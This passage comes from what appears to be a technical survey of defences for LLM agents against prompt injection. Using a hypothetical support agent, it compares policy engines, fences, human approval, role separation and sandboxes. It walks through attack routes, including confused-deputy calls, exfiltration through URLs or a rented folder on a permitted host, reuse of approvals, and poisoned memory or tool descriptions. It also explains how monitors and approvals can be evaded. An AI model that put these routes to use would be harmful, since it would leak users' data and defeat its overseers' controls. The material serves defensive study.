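The last is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. In the researchers' demonstration, a third-party web search agent sent the smart-lock agent a request to open the front door, and the lock agent opened it. With SEAgent, the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the door matched a rule, so the engine blocked the call.

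SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. It also reduced the rate to zero on an extended version of InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, where poisoned documents had succeeded against the undefended agent in 50% to 80% of cases. The evidence for attacks between agents comes from the smart-lock case rather than a benchmark. Rule checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average.

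Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on API-Bank, a different set of tasks. SEAgent raised none in tasks with one or two tools, but blocked two of the tasks with three or more (5.13%). In both, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so this would remove the protection along with the false alarms.

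The support agent would run into this problem constantly, because its tickets are unfiltered text from outside and it has to send an email after reading each one. If the company labelled both tools accurately, the rule would deny every reply. If it labelled `fetch_url` as read-only, the published rules would let a hijacked agent send customer data out in a web address. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, so a company that wanted a real boundary would have to add a final rule denying everything else.

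### The intent-graph audit

Shavit's audit from November 2026 derives the permitted calls from the user's request, as Progent does, but never updates them. Shavit works for Silverfort, which sells identity security, but reports a result that does not promote that business: the audit's scores did not help to detect a person who takes over someone else's account.

Before the agent reads anything, GPT-5.2 writes an *intent graph* from the request and the list of tools. Each node is a step of the task, with the tools it may use and conditions on their arguments. An arrow from one node to another means the first step must come before the second. If a user asks who is invited to a networking event, for example, the graph contains only calendar and contact lookups. If the event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker and the agent tries to follow it, the audit blocks the call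 because `send_email` isn't in the graph.

Writing the graph takes about 3.6 seconds. After that, ordinary code checks each call in a median of 5.7 microseconds. It blocks calls that come too early or use a tool that isn't in the graph, and flags calls whose arguments break a condition.

Shavit tested the audit on 76 AgentDojo tasks set aside for testing, by replaying old GPT-4o logs and assuming that every flagged call would have failed. The attack success rate fell from 45.7% to 3.3%, but the audit blocked or flagged at least one call in 40% of legitimate tasks. The table shows what each part contributes. In the table, an attack counts as stopped if the audit catches the first step that writes or sends something, which lowers the success rate from 3.3% to 2.0%.

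| Checks applied | Attack success | Legitimate tasks with a blocked or flagged call | Legitimate tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Permitted tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Permitted tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Permitted tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Permitted tools and arguments, except for lookups of the user's own data | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

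A list of permitted tools provides most of the protection. Checking the order of steps against a graph does more harm than good, because agents often do legitimate work in an order that the graph doesn't include. Exempting lookups of the user's own data seems clearly worthwhile, since it halves the number of blocked tasks without letting more attacks through.

The exemption would be dangerous for the support agent, though. A dishonest customer could submit a ticket asking the agent to look up C-1043 and include her invoices in the reply. The lookup would be exempt, and the reply would go to the address on the dishonest customer's own account, as the policy requires.

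A second model reviews the flagged and blocked calls. It receives the request, the graph, the earlier calls and the call in question, but never the tools' output, so instructions injected into a document can't reach it directly. In the version with exempt lookups, it allowed 7 of the 28 legitimate calls that the audit had stopped and none of the 226 harmful ones. The share of legitimate tasks with a stopped call fell from 27.6% to 21.1%, and each review took about 3.6 seconds. An attacker might still reach this model through a call's arguments, which can contain the attacker's text, but Shavit did not test that.

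AgentDojo's own defence, which picks the tools in advance, let through 6.5% of attacks on the same tasks without reducing utility. That figure isn't directly comparable because it comes from live runs, in which the agent could try another approach after a refusal. Still, most of the protection seems to come from picking the tools in advance, which is the simplest step.

### When a permitted call does harm

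All these engines check whether a call is permitted, so they do not stop attacks that need only permitted calls. The bank fraud is one such attack, because the support policy allows both the invoice lookup and the email to the customer's own address. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, and they removed two AgentDojo attacks that get the agent to choose a different but genuine hotel.

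*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, describes an agent that emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address she had named in her request. The recipient was correct, and the written policy didn't prohibit sending that content. The paper also reports that in AgentDojo's simulated bank, injected payments went to payees the user already knew. The benchmark doesn't count these payments as successful attacks.

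*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that permission to use a certain argument doesn't show that the user asked for the action. The support policy has this gap too. It fixes the recipient of an email but not the number of emails, so a hijacked agent could send the customer five hundred. The company can easily add a limit of one reply per ticket.

A policy can also depend on where an argument came from, as in systems with labels. The policy engine in *AgentCap* (2026) can permit a payment that the user requested and reject one whose recipient came from a document. Checking an argument's source doesn't help with a false account number inside the text of an email. The company could require any account number in a reply to be its own, but the attacker could get the model to include a false telephone number instead.

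### When a model writes the policy

A policy can be valid in form and still allow the wrong calls. *Reparo* (2026) had language models write access policies for existing software projects. After automatic repairs, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid in form. Their decisions agreed with separately generated test cases 98.2% to 99.6% of the time in the policy language OpenFGA, but only 82.0% to 86.5% in Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% in Rego. Some of the test cases may themselves have been wrong, so these figures don't measure the policies' errors exactly.

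*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found worse errors when a model wrote each policy in a single attempt. The model made errors in 62.5% of the policies that should deny something. In 60% of the policies that depended on who owns a record, it left out the ownership condition. Permission for "the assigned nurse" became permission for any nurse. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". If the same mistake in the support policy turned "the customer who wrote the ticket" into "any customer", the engine would reliably allow the theft.

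These studies concern standing rules for whole organisations, which are harder to write than rules for one request. Progent's results suggest that models write single-request rules quite well. But the support company needs only a few lines, which an employee who knows the business can read in a minute, so it has little reason to let a model write them. Hand-written rules also reduced attack success on ASB to zero, compared with 3.9% under Progent's generated policies. Most of the attacks that succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to legitimate ones, and a person who knew which tools to trust could tell them apart.

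### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A policy is hard to write in advance when the right arguments for a tool call are not yet known. Suppose a user asks an assistant to refund the person who sent her money last week. A policy that only lists permitted tools must include `send_money`, which would let a hijacked agent send any amount to anyone.

*ToolFence* (2026) lets a policy tie an argument to a particular field in the result of an earlier call. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with policies that describe whole sequences of calls. For the refund, the agent must first list the transactions, and may then send money only to someone who paid the user in the past week, and only in an amount received that week. The policy must check that the sender and the amount come from the same transaction. If it checks them separately, an attacker who sent the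 user a penny could collect the sum that someone else had paid.

Tiffany and colleagues, most of them at Google, assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. This tests a policy better than measuring how often attacks fool the agent, because the model's own resistance can't improve the result. With four recent models, including Claude Opus 5, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for a list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the researchers chose attacks that misuse the tools the task needs. Sapien ruled out 64.6% of these with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the list ruled out 32.4%.

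Over 80% of the remaining attacks on each benchmark depended on the meaning of text, such as the content of a message, or on instructions that the user had told the agent to follow. On Toolathlon, another 16% got through because the model had written a looser policy than it could have. The agents completed nearly as many tasks with a policy as without one, but an average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mainly because writing the policy is slow.

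Some requests don't determine which tools the agent will need. If the user asks the agent to do everything on her to-do list, Sapien first allows it only to fetch the list, then has a model write the rest of the policy from the list's contents. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the decision to the list, so its contents count as part of her request. This is reasonable for a list that only she can edit. But if the employee tells the support agent to do whatever ticket 8812 requires, the model would write the policy from a stranger's text, and the pasted message could include a request for permission to look up C-1043. In their security analysis, Tiffany and colleagues assume that a policy written from an attacker's text allows every call.

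The support company could avoid this by combining a policy engine with a typed handoff. An employee would write one policy for each kind of ticket, and the reader would return only the ticket's topic, which the runtime would use to choose the policy. The attacker could then at most get the agent to work under the wrong policy, so every policy has to be safe even when it doesn't suit the ticket. A policy for address changes would be unsafe if it let the agent edit the email address on an account, because the engine would allow an edit that sends the next invoice to the attacker.

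## Withdrawing tools and requiring approval

A policy engine applies the same rules to the first tool call and the last. But the attacker can influence the support agent only after the agent has read the ticket, so the company could restrict the agent more from then on. It could withdraw some tools when the agent opens the ticket, or keep them and have an employee approve each use. Which tools to restrict depends on what an attacker could do by combining them.

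### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The support agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. A request that loads an image is enough to send data out, as *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains. GitHub's MCP server also had all three parts. It could read private repositories, read public issues that anyone can file, and publish private data in a pull request. Vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route out, but they can't do that for users who combine tools from different sources. Willison advises those users to avoid combining the three parts.

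If the support agent could read tickets and invoices but could only show its draft to the employee, it would have two of the trifecta's three properties. The attacker might still take control of the model, but he would have no way to receive the records. If the company then added a tool for deleting tickets, the agent would still avoid the trifecta because it couldn't send anything out, but the pasted message could make it delete every open ticket.

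Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- **A**: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B**: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C**: it can change state or communicate externally.

Deleting a ticket changes state, so the agent now has all three. Meta says such an agent shouldn't work autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

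Meta's example is an email assistant that an attacker tries to hijack through a spam message. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders (BC), run it without any private data (AC), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (AB). The support company can't use the first two, because its tickets come from strangers and its answers depend on customer records, so its remaining options are to restrict the recipients or have a person check the drafts.

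The Rule of Two also permits some harmful agents. Suppose the company has another agent that reads public product reviews and posts replies. It has no private data, so it satisfies the rule, but an attacker's review could make it announce a false product recall in the company's name. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that Meta's diagram marked this combination of A and C as safe. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover spam or misinformation in an agent's answers, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it. The rule might also permit the bank fraud, because an agent that can write only to the customer's own address might count as AB and could still send her a false account number.

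Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it can reach internal systems. Meta doesn't explain in detail when such a switch is safe.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

A *fence* is a rule that withdraws tools at a given point and doesn't restore them during the task. Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026) uses the formal framework PlanTERS to prove where a fence has to go. PlanTERS describes agents that, like CaMeL, fix their plan before they read anything untrusted. A trusted program executes the plan, and the model does steps such as summarising an email. A monitor allows or denies every tool call and every read of untrusted content. An injection can make the model issue a call that isn't in the plan.

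Security is hard to define for such an agent. Suppose a calendar assistant sends the user's availability to anyone who emails a meeting request. Under the strictest classical definition, *noninterference*, nothing an outsider receives may depend on the user's data, so the assistant would be insecure even when it works as intended. Under another definition, the assistant might be insecure whenever its model obeys an injected instruction. But that would include an attacker's email that makes the assistant send him the user's availability, which he could have learned by asking for a meeting.

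Dongol therefore compares the agent with a *reference agent*, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. Let $D_{\text{agent}}$ be the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending some text to the real agent, and $D_{\text{ref}}$ the same set for the reference agent. The agent is *relatively secure* if

$$D_{\text{agent}} \subseteq D_{\text{ref}}.$$

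The calendar assistant passes this test when an injection requests the calendar, because a genuine meeting request also makes the reference agent send the calendar. The assistant fails if it also has access to a password reset code and an injection makes it send the code, because no email would make the reference agent do that.

Under this definition, an agent can count as relatively secure even if an injection makes it reveal far more than the plan normally would. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a code and tells him whether he was right, and an injection makes the agent send him the whole code. The agent still meets the definition because, for any two codes, a well-chosen guess would already distinguish them. Dongol also defines a stricter version in which the reference agent's input can't depend on the secret. This agent fails the stricter version, but fences satisfy it.

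### The fence theorem

The fence theorem says that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan and whatever text the attacker writes, under four conditions:

- When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call.
- Nothing restores those tools during the task.
- Each injection is a single tool call.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The secrets can affect what an injected call contains, but not whether or when the model makes it.

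The theorem also assumes that the attacker sees the contents and order of the messages he receives, but not their exact timing or the calls the monitor refuses.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. When the model makes an injected call, the monitor denies it, so nothing changes and the attacker sees nothing. The reference agent can wait for that step. All other steps come from the plan and are the same for both agents, so the attacker receives the same messages from both. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the whole theory, which is about 31,600 lines long. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, helped generate the proofs, but this matters little because Isabelle checked each one. It is harder to tell whether the definitions describe agents that companies use.

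The third condition rules out an injection that runs a small program. Such a program could copy a secret into the variable that holds the reply, and the plan itself would then send the secret in a call that the monitor has to allow. A fence still works if the runtime discards everything the injected program writes and the fence also covers further reads.

The fourth condition is less realistic, because a model can base its behaviour on anything in its context. For example, a hijacked model might repeatedly make calls that the monitor denies, but only when a customer has unpaid invoices. This would delay the reply to that customer, and the theorem doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the delay.

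### Late, middle and early fences

Suppose an agent has to read an untrusted email and a secret, and its plan includes a step that withdraws the tool for sending messages. There are three places for that step:

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injection can send out |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read the secret, withdraw the tool | The secret, just before the tool disappears |
| Middle | Read the email, withdraw the tool, read the secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
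| Early | Withdraw the tool, read the email, read the secret | Nothing |

Withdrawing the sending tool after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret protects only data the agent reads afterwards. An agent often starts with private data from an earlier conversation, and the model can send that data as soon as it has read the email.

The comparison with a reference agent comes from research on Spectre and similar attacks, which exploit processors that run instructions before determining whether they are needed. Programmers can stop those attacks with a barrier just before the vulnerable code. An agent needs the barrier earlier because the injected text specifies the harmful call, and the model can make that call at any time after reading the text.

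An agent that handles one ticket after another eventually needs its withdrawn tools back. In one of Dongol's examples, a daily report from the user restores the sending tool while a malicious email from the day before is still in the model's context, so the model can send the new report to the attacker. The runtime should restore tools only when it starts a session with an empty context.

Long-term memory can carry untrusted text into a new session. In a 2024 attack called SpAIware, a malicious web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its memory, which it loaded into every later conversation. If a system treats this memory as trusted, such an instruction can reach the model while it still has all its tools, so loading memory has to withdraw tools just as reading a web page does.

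MCP tool descriptions need the same treatment, because a malicious server can hide instructions in them. Withdrawing that server's own tools isn't enough, because the hidden instructions can lead the model to misuse another server's tools, for instance by sending the user's mail to the attacker through a trusted mail server.

### Why a fence breaks the support agent's task

Suppose the company withdraws `query_customer_db`, `fetch_url` and `send_email` when the agent reads ticket 8812. The runtime can fetch the customer's invoices beforehand, since it can identify the account that submitted the ticket. The attacker then can't obtain other customers' records or send anything out, but the agent can't send the reply either.

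PlanTERS doesn't count the agent's inability to reply as a failure, because it compares the agent with a reference agent that is behind the same fence and can't reply either. A monitor that denied every call would also pass, so Dongol says developers must check separately whether the agent still completes its tasks. GitHub users would have the same problem, because a fence that stops an agent from publishing private data in a pull request could also stop it from fixing a reported issue, which may require a pull request.

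The company could have the model draft the reply, then clear the model's context and restore `send_email` in a new session, where ordinary code sends the draft. This resembles Willison's split between a planner and a reader. The attacker's text could still influence the draft.

The fence theorem doesn't apply to the original support agent, which chooses each call after reading the last result and so has no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. PlanTERS also excludes systems of several agents, and tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. It covers only leaks, so an injection that deletes tickets without revealing anything is out of scope, though a fence that withdrew the deletion tool would still prevent the deletion.

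### Approving a tool or an exact call

If the agent has to send an email after reading the ticket, the company can require an employee to approve the email. Two examples in PlanTERS show that it matters exactly what the employee approves.

In the first case, an agent reads an email, the user approves a reply, and the agent sends it. The approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. An attacker's email includes an instruction to send some private data, and the model follows it just after the user approves her reply. The monitor allows the call because it has an approval on record. The attacker receives the private data, and the user's reply never goes out because the injected call used up her approval.

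In the second example, the user approves the exact arguments of the call. An injected call is executed only if it is identical to the approved reply. The agent therefore sends only approved replies, and it eventually sends all of them unless the model keeps obeying injections forever.

One leak remains, which occurs when the model tries to send a private value that equals the approved reply. The monitor allows the call, so the reply goes out one step early. The attacker receives the same message either way, but if he can time the agent precisely, he learns whether the private value matches the reply. This hardly matters for the support agent, because a customer's record is very unlikely to match a whole email, but it could matter for an agent that sends short codes.

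A limit on the number of calls has the same flaw as approving a tool. If the support company allows one email per ticket, an injected email can use up the allowance, and the runtime then blocks the real reply. Dongol shows that such a limit prevents leaks through the sending tool if the plan uses up the allowance before reading anything untrusted, but an agent that answers tickets has to read the ticket before it can reply.

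### How carefully people review requests

The proof for exact approvals assumes that the user approves only what she wants to send. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment measuring how much they miss.

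The company hired 1,053 professional testers and told them they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

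Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a classifier checks each tool call in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this comparison, because it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code or data at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But data from ordinary use also suggests that people rarely look closely at permission requests. Users approve 97% of them, and 62% of users have at some point switched the requests off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

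Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that the classifier does better, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He had earlier called 95% a failing grade for a web security product. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of what the classifier adds. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, not the classifier. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and would still prefer agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

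Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its requests to run a single action. A user may reject a plan because it does the wrong job, not because it is dangerous, so the difference doesn't prove that people are better at spotting attacks in plans, but it does suggest that they read plans more closely. The support company might therefore get more careful reviews by asking for one approval per ticket, on the finished reply, than by asking before every tool call.

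### What the reviewer can see

The testers missed commands whose danger was visible on the screen, and often the danger can't be seen there. Uploading code to a repository is routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public, but the command may look the same in both cases. Anthropic improved its classifier mainly by giving it more of this missing information, such as whether the destination is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After these changes, the classifier missed 7% of deliberately designed attacks, down from 12%.

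An employee who reviews the support agent's replies needs similar information. If the screen shows only the email with its payment details, she can't tell that the account number came from the pasted message. Approving the exact text ensures only that the agent sends what she saw, including the false number. The screen could mark every account number, telephone number and link that doesn't appear in the company's records. These marks would give her something specific to check, although she might ignore them when tired.

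### Dividing the agent's work among four roles

A company that relies on approvals also has to make sure that the action it carries out is the one someone approved. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, published in September, tests an architecture that applies separation of duties to agents that run commands on a computer. It has four roles:

1. The *planner* drafts an action. In this design the planner is the agent itself, and Jing assumes that an attacker may control it completely.
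2. The *policy gate*, a policy engine outside the model, allows the action, denies it, or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, the gate denies it.
3. The *executor* holds the permissions. It checks the approval again just before it carries out the action.
4. The *auditor* reviews the log at regular intervals and reports anything unresolved.

The agent can submit an ordinary command or a structured request that specifies an operation from a fixed list, a full file path and typed arguments. The gate can evaluate a structured request without interpreting the command language. The agent can't modify the gate, its rules or the log.

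Each approval applies to the exact bytes of the file that the executor will run, and works only once. Jing added both restrictions after finding flaws in earlier versions by running attacks rather than by reviewing the design. At first, an approval covered only the description of the action, so the agent could get a harmless file approved and then replace its contents. In a live test, two of seven such attacks deleted a decoy file, and none did after Jing fixed the flaw. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval, compared with 100% after Jing made approvals single-use.

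The main test used 117 dangerous commands written to get past the rules, and 54 legitimate tasks:

| Configuration | Dangerous commands permitted | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of a command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Separating the roles still let through almost a third of the commands. The sandbox stopped most of these, but it also caused all the refusals of legitimate work. The gate allowed changes in some folders where the sandbox did not, so the gate approved tasks that then failed. A company could probably avoid some of these failures by giving both the same list of folders.

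Jing counted every request for approval as granted, so these figures don't measure how well human approval works. They represent the worst case, in which the agent approves its own requests. An attentive reviewer would probably have stopped some of the attacks.

The last row of the table comes mostly from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that tested the sandbox, five succeeded (7.6%), but they were not the five that the simulation had predicted, so the similar totals may be a coincidence. Jing also worked alone, designed both the system and the benchmark, and ran the study on a single Windows computer.

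Jing also asked three hosted models to judge commands and told them to require approval before anything dangerous. By Jing's count, they permitted 94.7% of the attempts to get past the rules. This figure exaggerates their failure, because a model that correctly asked for approval also counted as permitting the command. Their inconsistency is better evidence against using a model as the gate. When Jing presented each case five times, the answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

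The auditor depends on a complete log. The log lost 9.66% of its entries when two processes wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. Jing fixed this by letting only one process write at a time, which made each write about 4.5 times slower.

If the support agent could issue refunds, the company could apply the same restrictions to a supervisor's approval. Each approval would cover one amount, one recipient and one ticket, and the runtime would compare all three with the payment just before making it. The supervisor should be a person, because if a second agent read the same ticket and approved the refund, the attacker's text could influence both the request and the approval.

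## Isolating tools, processes and network access

Policies and approvals control whether a tool call may run. Once it runs, the tool's code determines what happens, and a flaw in that code can make a permitted call do something nobody approved.

Glow Labs, part of the security company Glow, found such a flaw in an MCP server for Puppeteer, software that lets an agent operate a web browser. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, injected text can make the agent use this server to start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The developer has approved web browsing, so the agent's software allows the call. A policy on the call's arguments might stop it, but whoever wrote the policy would probably have to anticipate the flaw.

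A malicious tool is worse because it can do harm without being called. Its code starts running when the runtime starts the server, and it can then read every file and password its process has access to. CaMeL's labels don't prevent this, since the interpreter tracks only the values that pass through it.

### A separate sandbox for each tool

A single sandbox around the whole support agent has to allow every connection that the theft of customer records requires, but no single tool needs all of them. The company could run each tool as a separate process, under its own account and with its own network rules:

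| Tool | Credential in its process | Where it can connect |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Read-only login for tickets | Ticket system |
| `query_customer_db` | Database login | Customer database |
| `fetch_url` | None | A few permitted web hosts |
| `send_email` | Mail login | Mail server |

An attacker who takes over the `fetch_url` process finds no password there and can't connect to the database. If all four tools shared a process, taking it over would give the attacker all three logins. Taking over `query_customer_db` is still serious, because the attacker can read whatever its login permits. But that process has no connection to the internet, so they would have to get the records out through the tool's results, the model and `send_email`, where the rules on recipients apply.

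Sandboxes differ in strength. The lightest kind filters a process's requests to the operating system. A container also gives the process its own file system and network settings, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other processes on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start. The support company might reasonably use containers for the four tools it wrote itself and a virtual machine for a tool that runs Python programs written by the model.

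### IsolateGPT

Separate sandboxes protect tools from each other, but the results of all the tools still end up in one model's context. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the model's work too. It addresses assistants such as ChatGPT, to which users can add apps by developers they don't know. Normally one model reads the descriptions and results of all the apps, so a malicious app can influence how the model uses the others.

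IsolateGPT has a central *hub* and a *spoke* for each app. A spoke is a separate process with its own instance of a language model and its own record of past conversations. The hub receives the user's request, uses a planning model to choose an app and, if the user agrees, gives that app's spoke the data it needs. Spokes can't contact each other directly. All messages go through ordinary programs in the hub and the spokes. These programs don't interpret the text, so they can't follow instructions in it.

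If the user wants to email a file from her cloud drive, the request crosses from one app to the other in four steps:

1. The email spoke's model works out that it needs a stored file. It picks this function from a general list, which doesn't reveal which apps the user has installed.
2. The hub finds the drive app and tells the email spoke what form the request and the answer must take. It gives the email spoke a temporary identifier instead of the drive app's name.
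3. The email spoke fills in the request. The hub asks the user for permission and passes the request on.
4. The drive spoke checks the request's format, fetches the file and returns it through the hub, again with the user's permission.

The hub compares each request for an exchange with the plan it made before any app ran, and adds a warning to the permission dialog if the request is unexpected. Users can allow an exchange once, for a session or permanently, but they can't give permanent permission for irreversible actions such as sending mail.

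Wu and colleagues tested IsolateGPT on 1,598 attacks. They took 1,054 from InjecAgent and added 544 in which an app tries to steal data stored by the assistant. In an ordinary assistant that also used GPT-4, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% of the attacks reached a permission dialog, and each dialog contained a warning.

Those attacks succeed only if the user approves them. If users approved them as often as the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands (86.4%), about 6.6% of all the attacks would succeed. The warnings may make people more careful, but the study didn't test this.

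The warnings would also be less useful for the support agent. Answering a ticket normally involves the customer database, so the hub would treat a request to it as expected and might not flag one for customer C-1043. Wu and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within one app, such as a malicious email that takes over only the email app.

IsolateGPT completed the same share of the benchmark's app tasks as the ordinary assistant. For about three quarters of requests it took less than 30% longer, but requests that involved several apps took about twice as long on average:

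| Type of request | Ordinary assistant | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps that exchange data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

Most of the extra time goes on planning and retrieving stored data, which the hub and every spoke do separately. On a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much. The researchers approved all permission requests automatically, so the times don't include how long a person would take to read each one.

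### Three attacks on the hub

*ACE*, a paper by Li, Mallick and colleagues for the 2026 NDSS security conference, presents three ways to attack IsolateGPT's public code. In each, a user asks for a taxi fare from two apps, MetroHail and the malicious QuickRide.

| Attack | Where the malicious text is | Effect on IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Planner manipulation | QuickRide's description | The planner leaves out MetroHail, and the user sees only QuickRide's fare |
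| Execution manager hijack | QuickRide's result | The user sees an inflated fare for MetroHail |
| Execution flow disruption | QuickRide's result | The assistant stops before it calls MetroHail and reports a technical error |

The second attack is surprising, because Wu and colleagues had used a very similar pair of taxi apps to show that one app couldn't change another's fare. Li and colleagues explain that the hub in the public code contains a model that reads each app's raw output. The apps ran in separate processes, but each could still pass text to that model. Li and colleagues demonstrate the attacks but don't measure how often they succeed.

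### Planning before choosing the tools

Li and colleagues' own system, ACE, takes its name from its three phases, abstract, concrete and execute:

1. The *abstract planner* sees only the user's request and, optionally, a trusted description of the setting. It invents the tools it would like to have, each with a name, a description and types for its inputs and outputs. It then writes a program that uses them, in a restricted form of Python.
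2. The *concrete planner* looks for an installed app to match each invented tool. It first discards apps with dissimilar descriptions, then has a model judge each remaining pair separately. ACE also checks the finished program against rules on which data each app may receive, using labels much as CaMeL does.
3. A program called the *orchestrator* runs the plan. Each app gets its own container with only the permissions it needs. The orchestrator passes data between the containers and checks that it has the right type.

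For the support agent, the abstract planner might invent a `TicketReader`, a `CustomerLookup` and an `EmailSender`, which the concrete planner would match to the company's tools. CaMeL also fixes its plan before it reads untrusted data, but its planner reads the descriptions of the installed tools. ACE treats those descriptions as untrusted too.

All three taxi attacks fail against ACE. QuickRide's description can't remove MetroHail, because the concrete planner considers each pair separately. When QuickRide returns text instead of a fare, ACE reports a type error for QuickRide and still shows MetroHail's real fare. But QuickRide could return a false number, which has the correct type.

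On InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, ACE never ran an app requested in the injected text, whichever model it used. On ordinary tasks, it ran the right app in 84% of cases with GPT-4o but only 61% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly because it often failed to match an invented tool to the right app.

On the ASB benchmark, ACE ran the attacker's app in three of 2,000 trials. Li and colleagues don't count these as security failures, because the app's description suited the user's task and the injected text had no effect. That is fair for a test of injection, but a malicious developer would write a description that suits popular tasks. ACE can't detect such an app in its second phase, so the user depends on the containers and data rules to limit what the app can do.

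The published speed comparison between ACE and IsolateGPT isn't reliable. Li and colleagues compare ACE's average of 21 seconds on tasks that involve many tools to IsolateGPT's 127 seconds. The IsolateGPT figure is the average for the two requests that needed the most apps, and IsolateGPT ran on an older model.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that Python is too complex for them to prove that the data rules always hold. If code escaped from the container that runs the plan, it could send the orchestrator calls that aren't in the plan, and the orchestrator couldn't detect them.

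The support company needs the first two phases less, because it chose its four tools itself and can write their descriptions. It would benefit mainly from the third phase, which limits the damage if one of those tools has a flaw.

### Outbound network rules

A sandboxed process can still do harm through the connections it can open. ITWeb observes that companies build AI systems quickly and often leave their outbound connections unrestricted. It recommends limiting each system to the services, ports and destinations it needs.

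Suppose the server that runs `fetch_url` can connect to 200 internal machines and any public website. Employees use the tool for only three purposes: reading the internal product manual, checking an internal page that lists current faults, and reading user guides that the company publishes through a cloud storage provider. The company could add these controls in order:

1. A firewall blocks all outgoing connections from the `fetch_url` process. The tool can now reach none of the 200 machines, and is useless.
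2. An administrator permits the three hosts that employees need, on the port for encrypted web traffic. The tool can reach 2 internal machines, or 1% of the original number, and one public host.
3. A *proxy*, a program that makes connections on behalf of others, checks where each request really leads. It looks up the numerical address behind the host's name, compares it with the addresses the company expects, and connects to exactly the address it checked. It does this again after every redirect, which Copilot Studio failed to do.
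4. A separate rule blocks the cloud metadata service for all tools. The first rule already covers it, but an administrator may later widen the list by mistake. Requests to this service may never pass through the company's main firewall, so the block should be on the machine itself.
5. A gateway adds passwords and keys to outgoing requests, so the tools and the model never receive them.

These rules apply whatever the model does, even if the attacker runs his own code in the `fetch_url` process. IsolateGPT has a coarser version of the second rule, which lets each app send requests only to its own root domain. An app from example.com could contact any host whose name ends in example.com.

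### How a permitted host can carry data out

The storage provider keeps files for thousands of customers under the same host name, and an attacker can rent a folder there too. In the message pasted into the ticket, the attacker could then tell the model to request a file from that folder and include the customer's invoice details in the web address. The proxy lets the request through because the host is on the list, its numerical address is correct and there is no redirect. The attacker then reads the details in the folder's access log.

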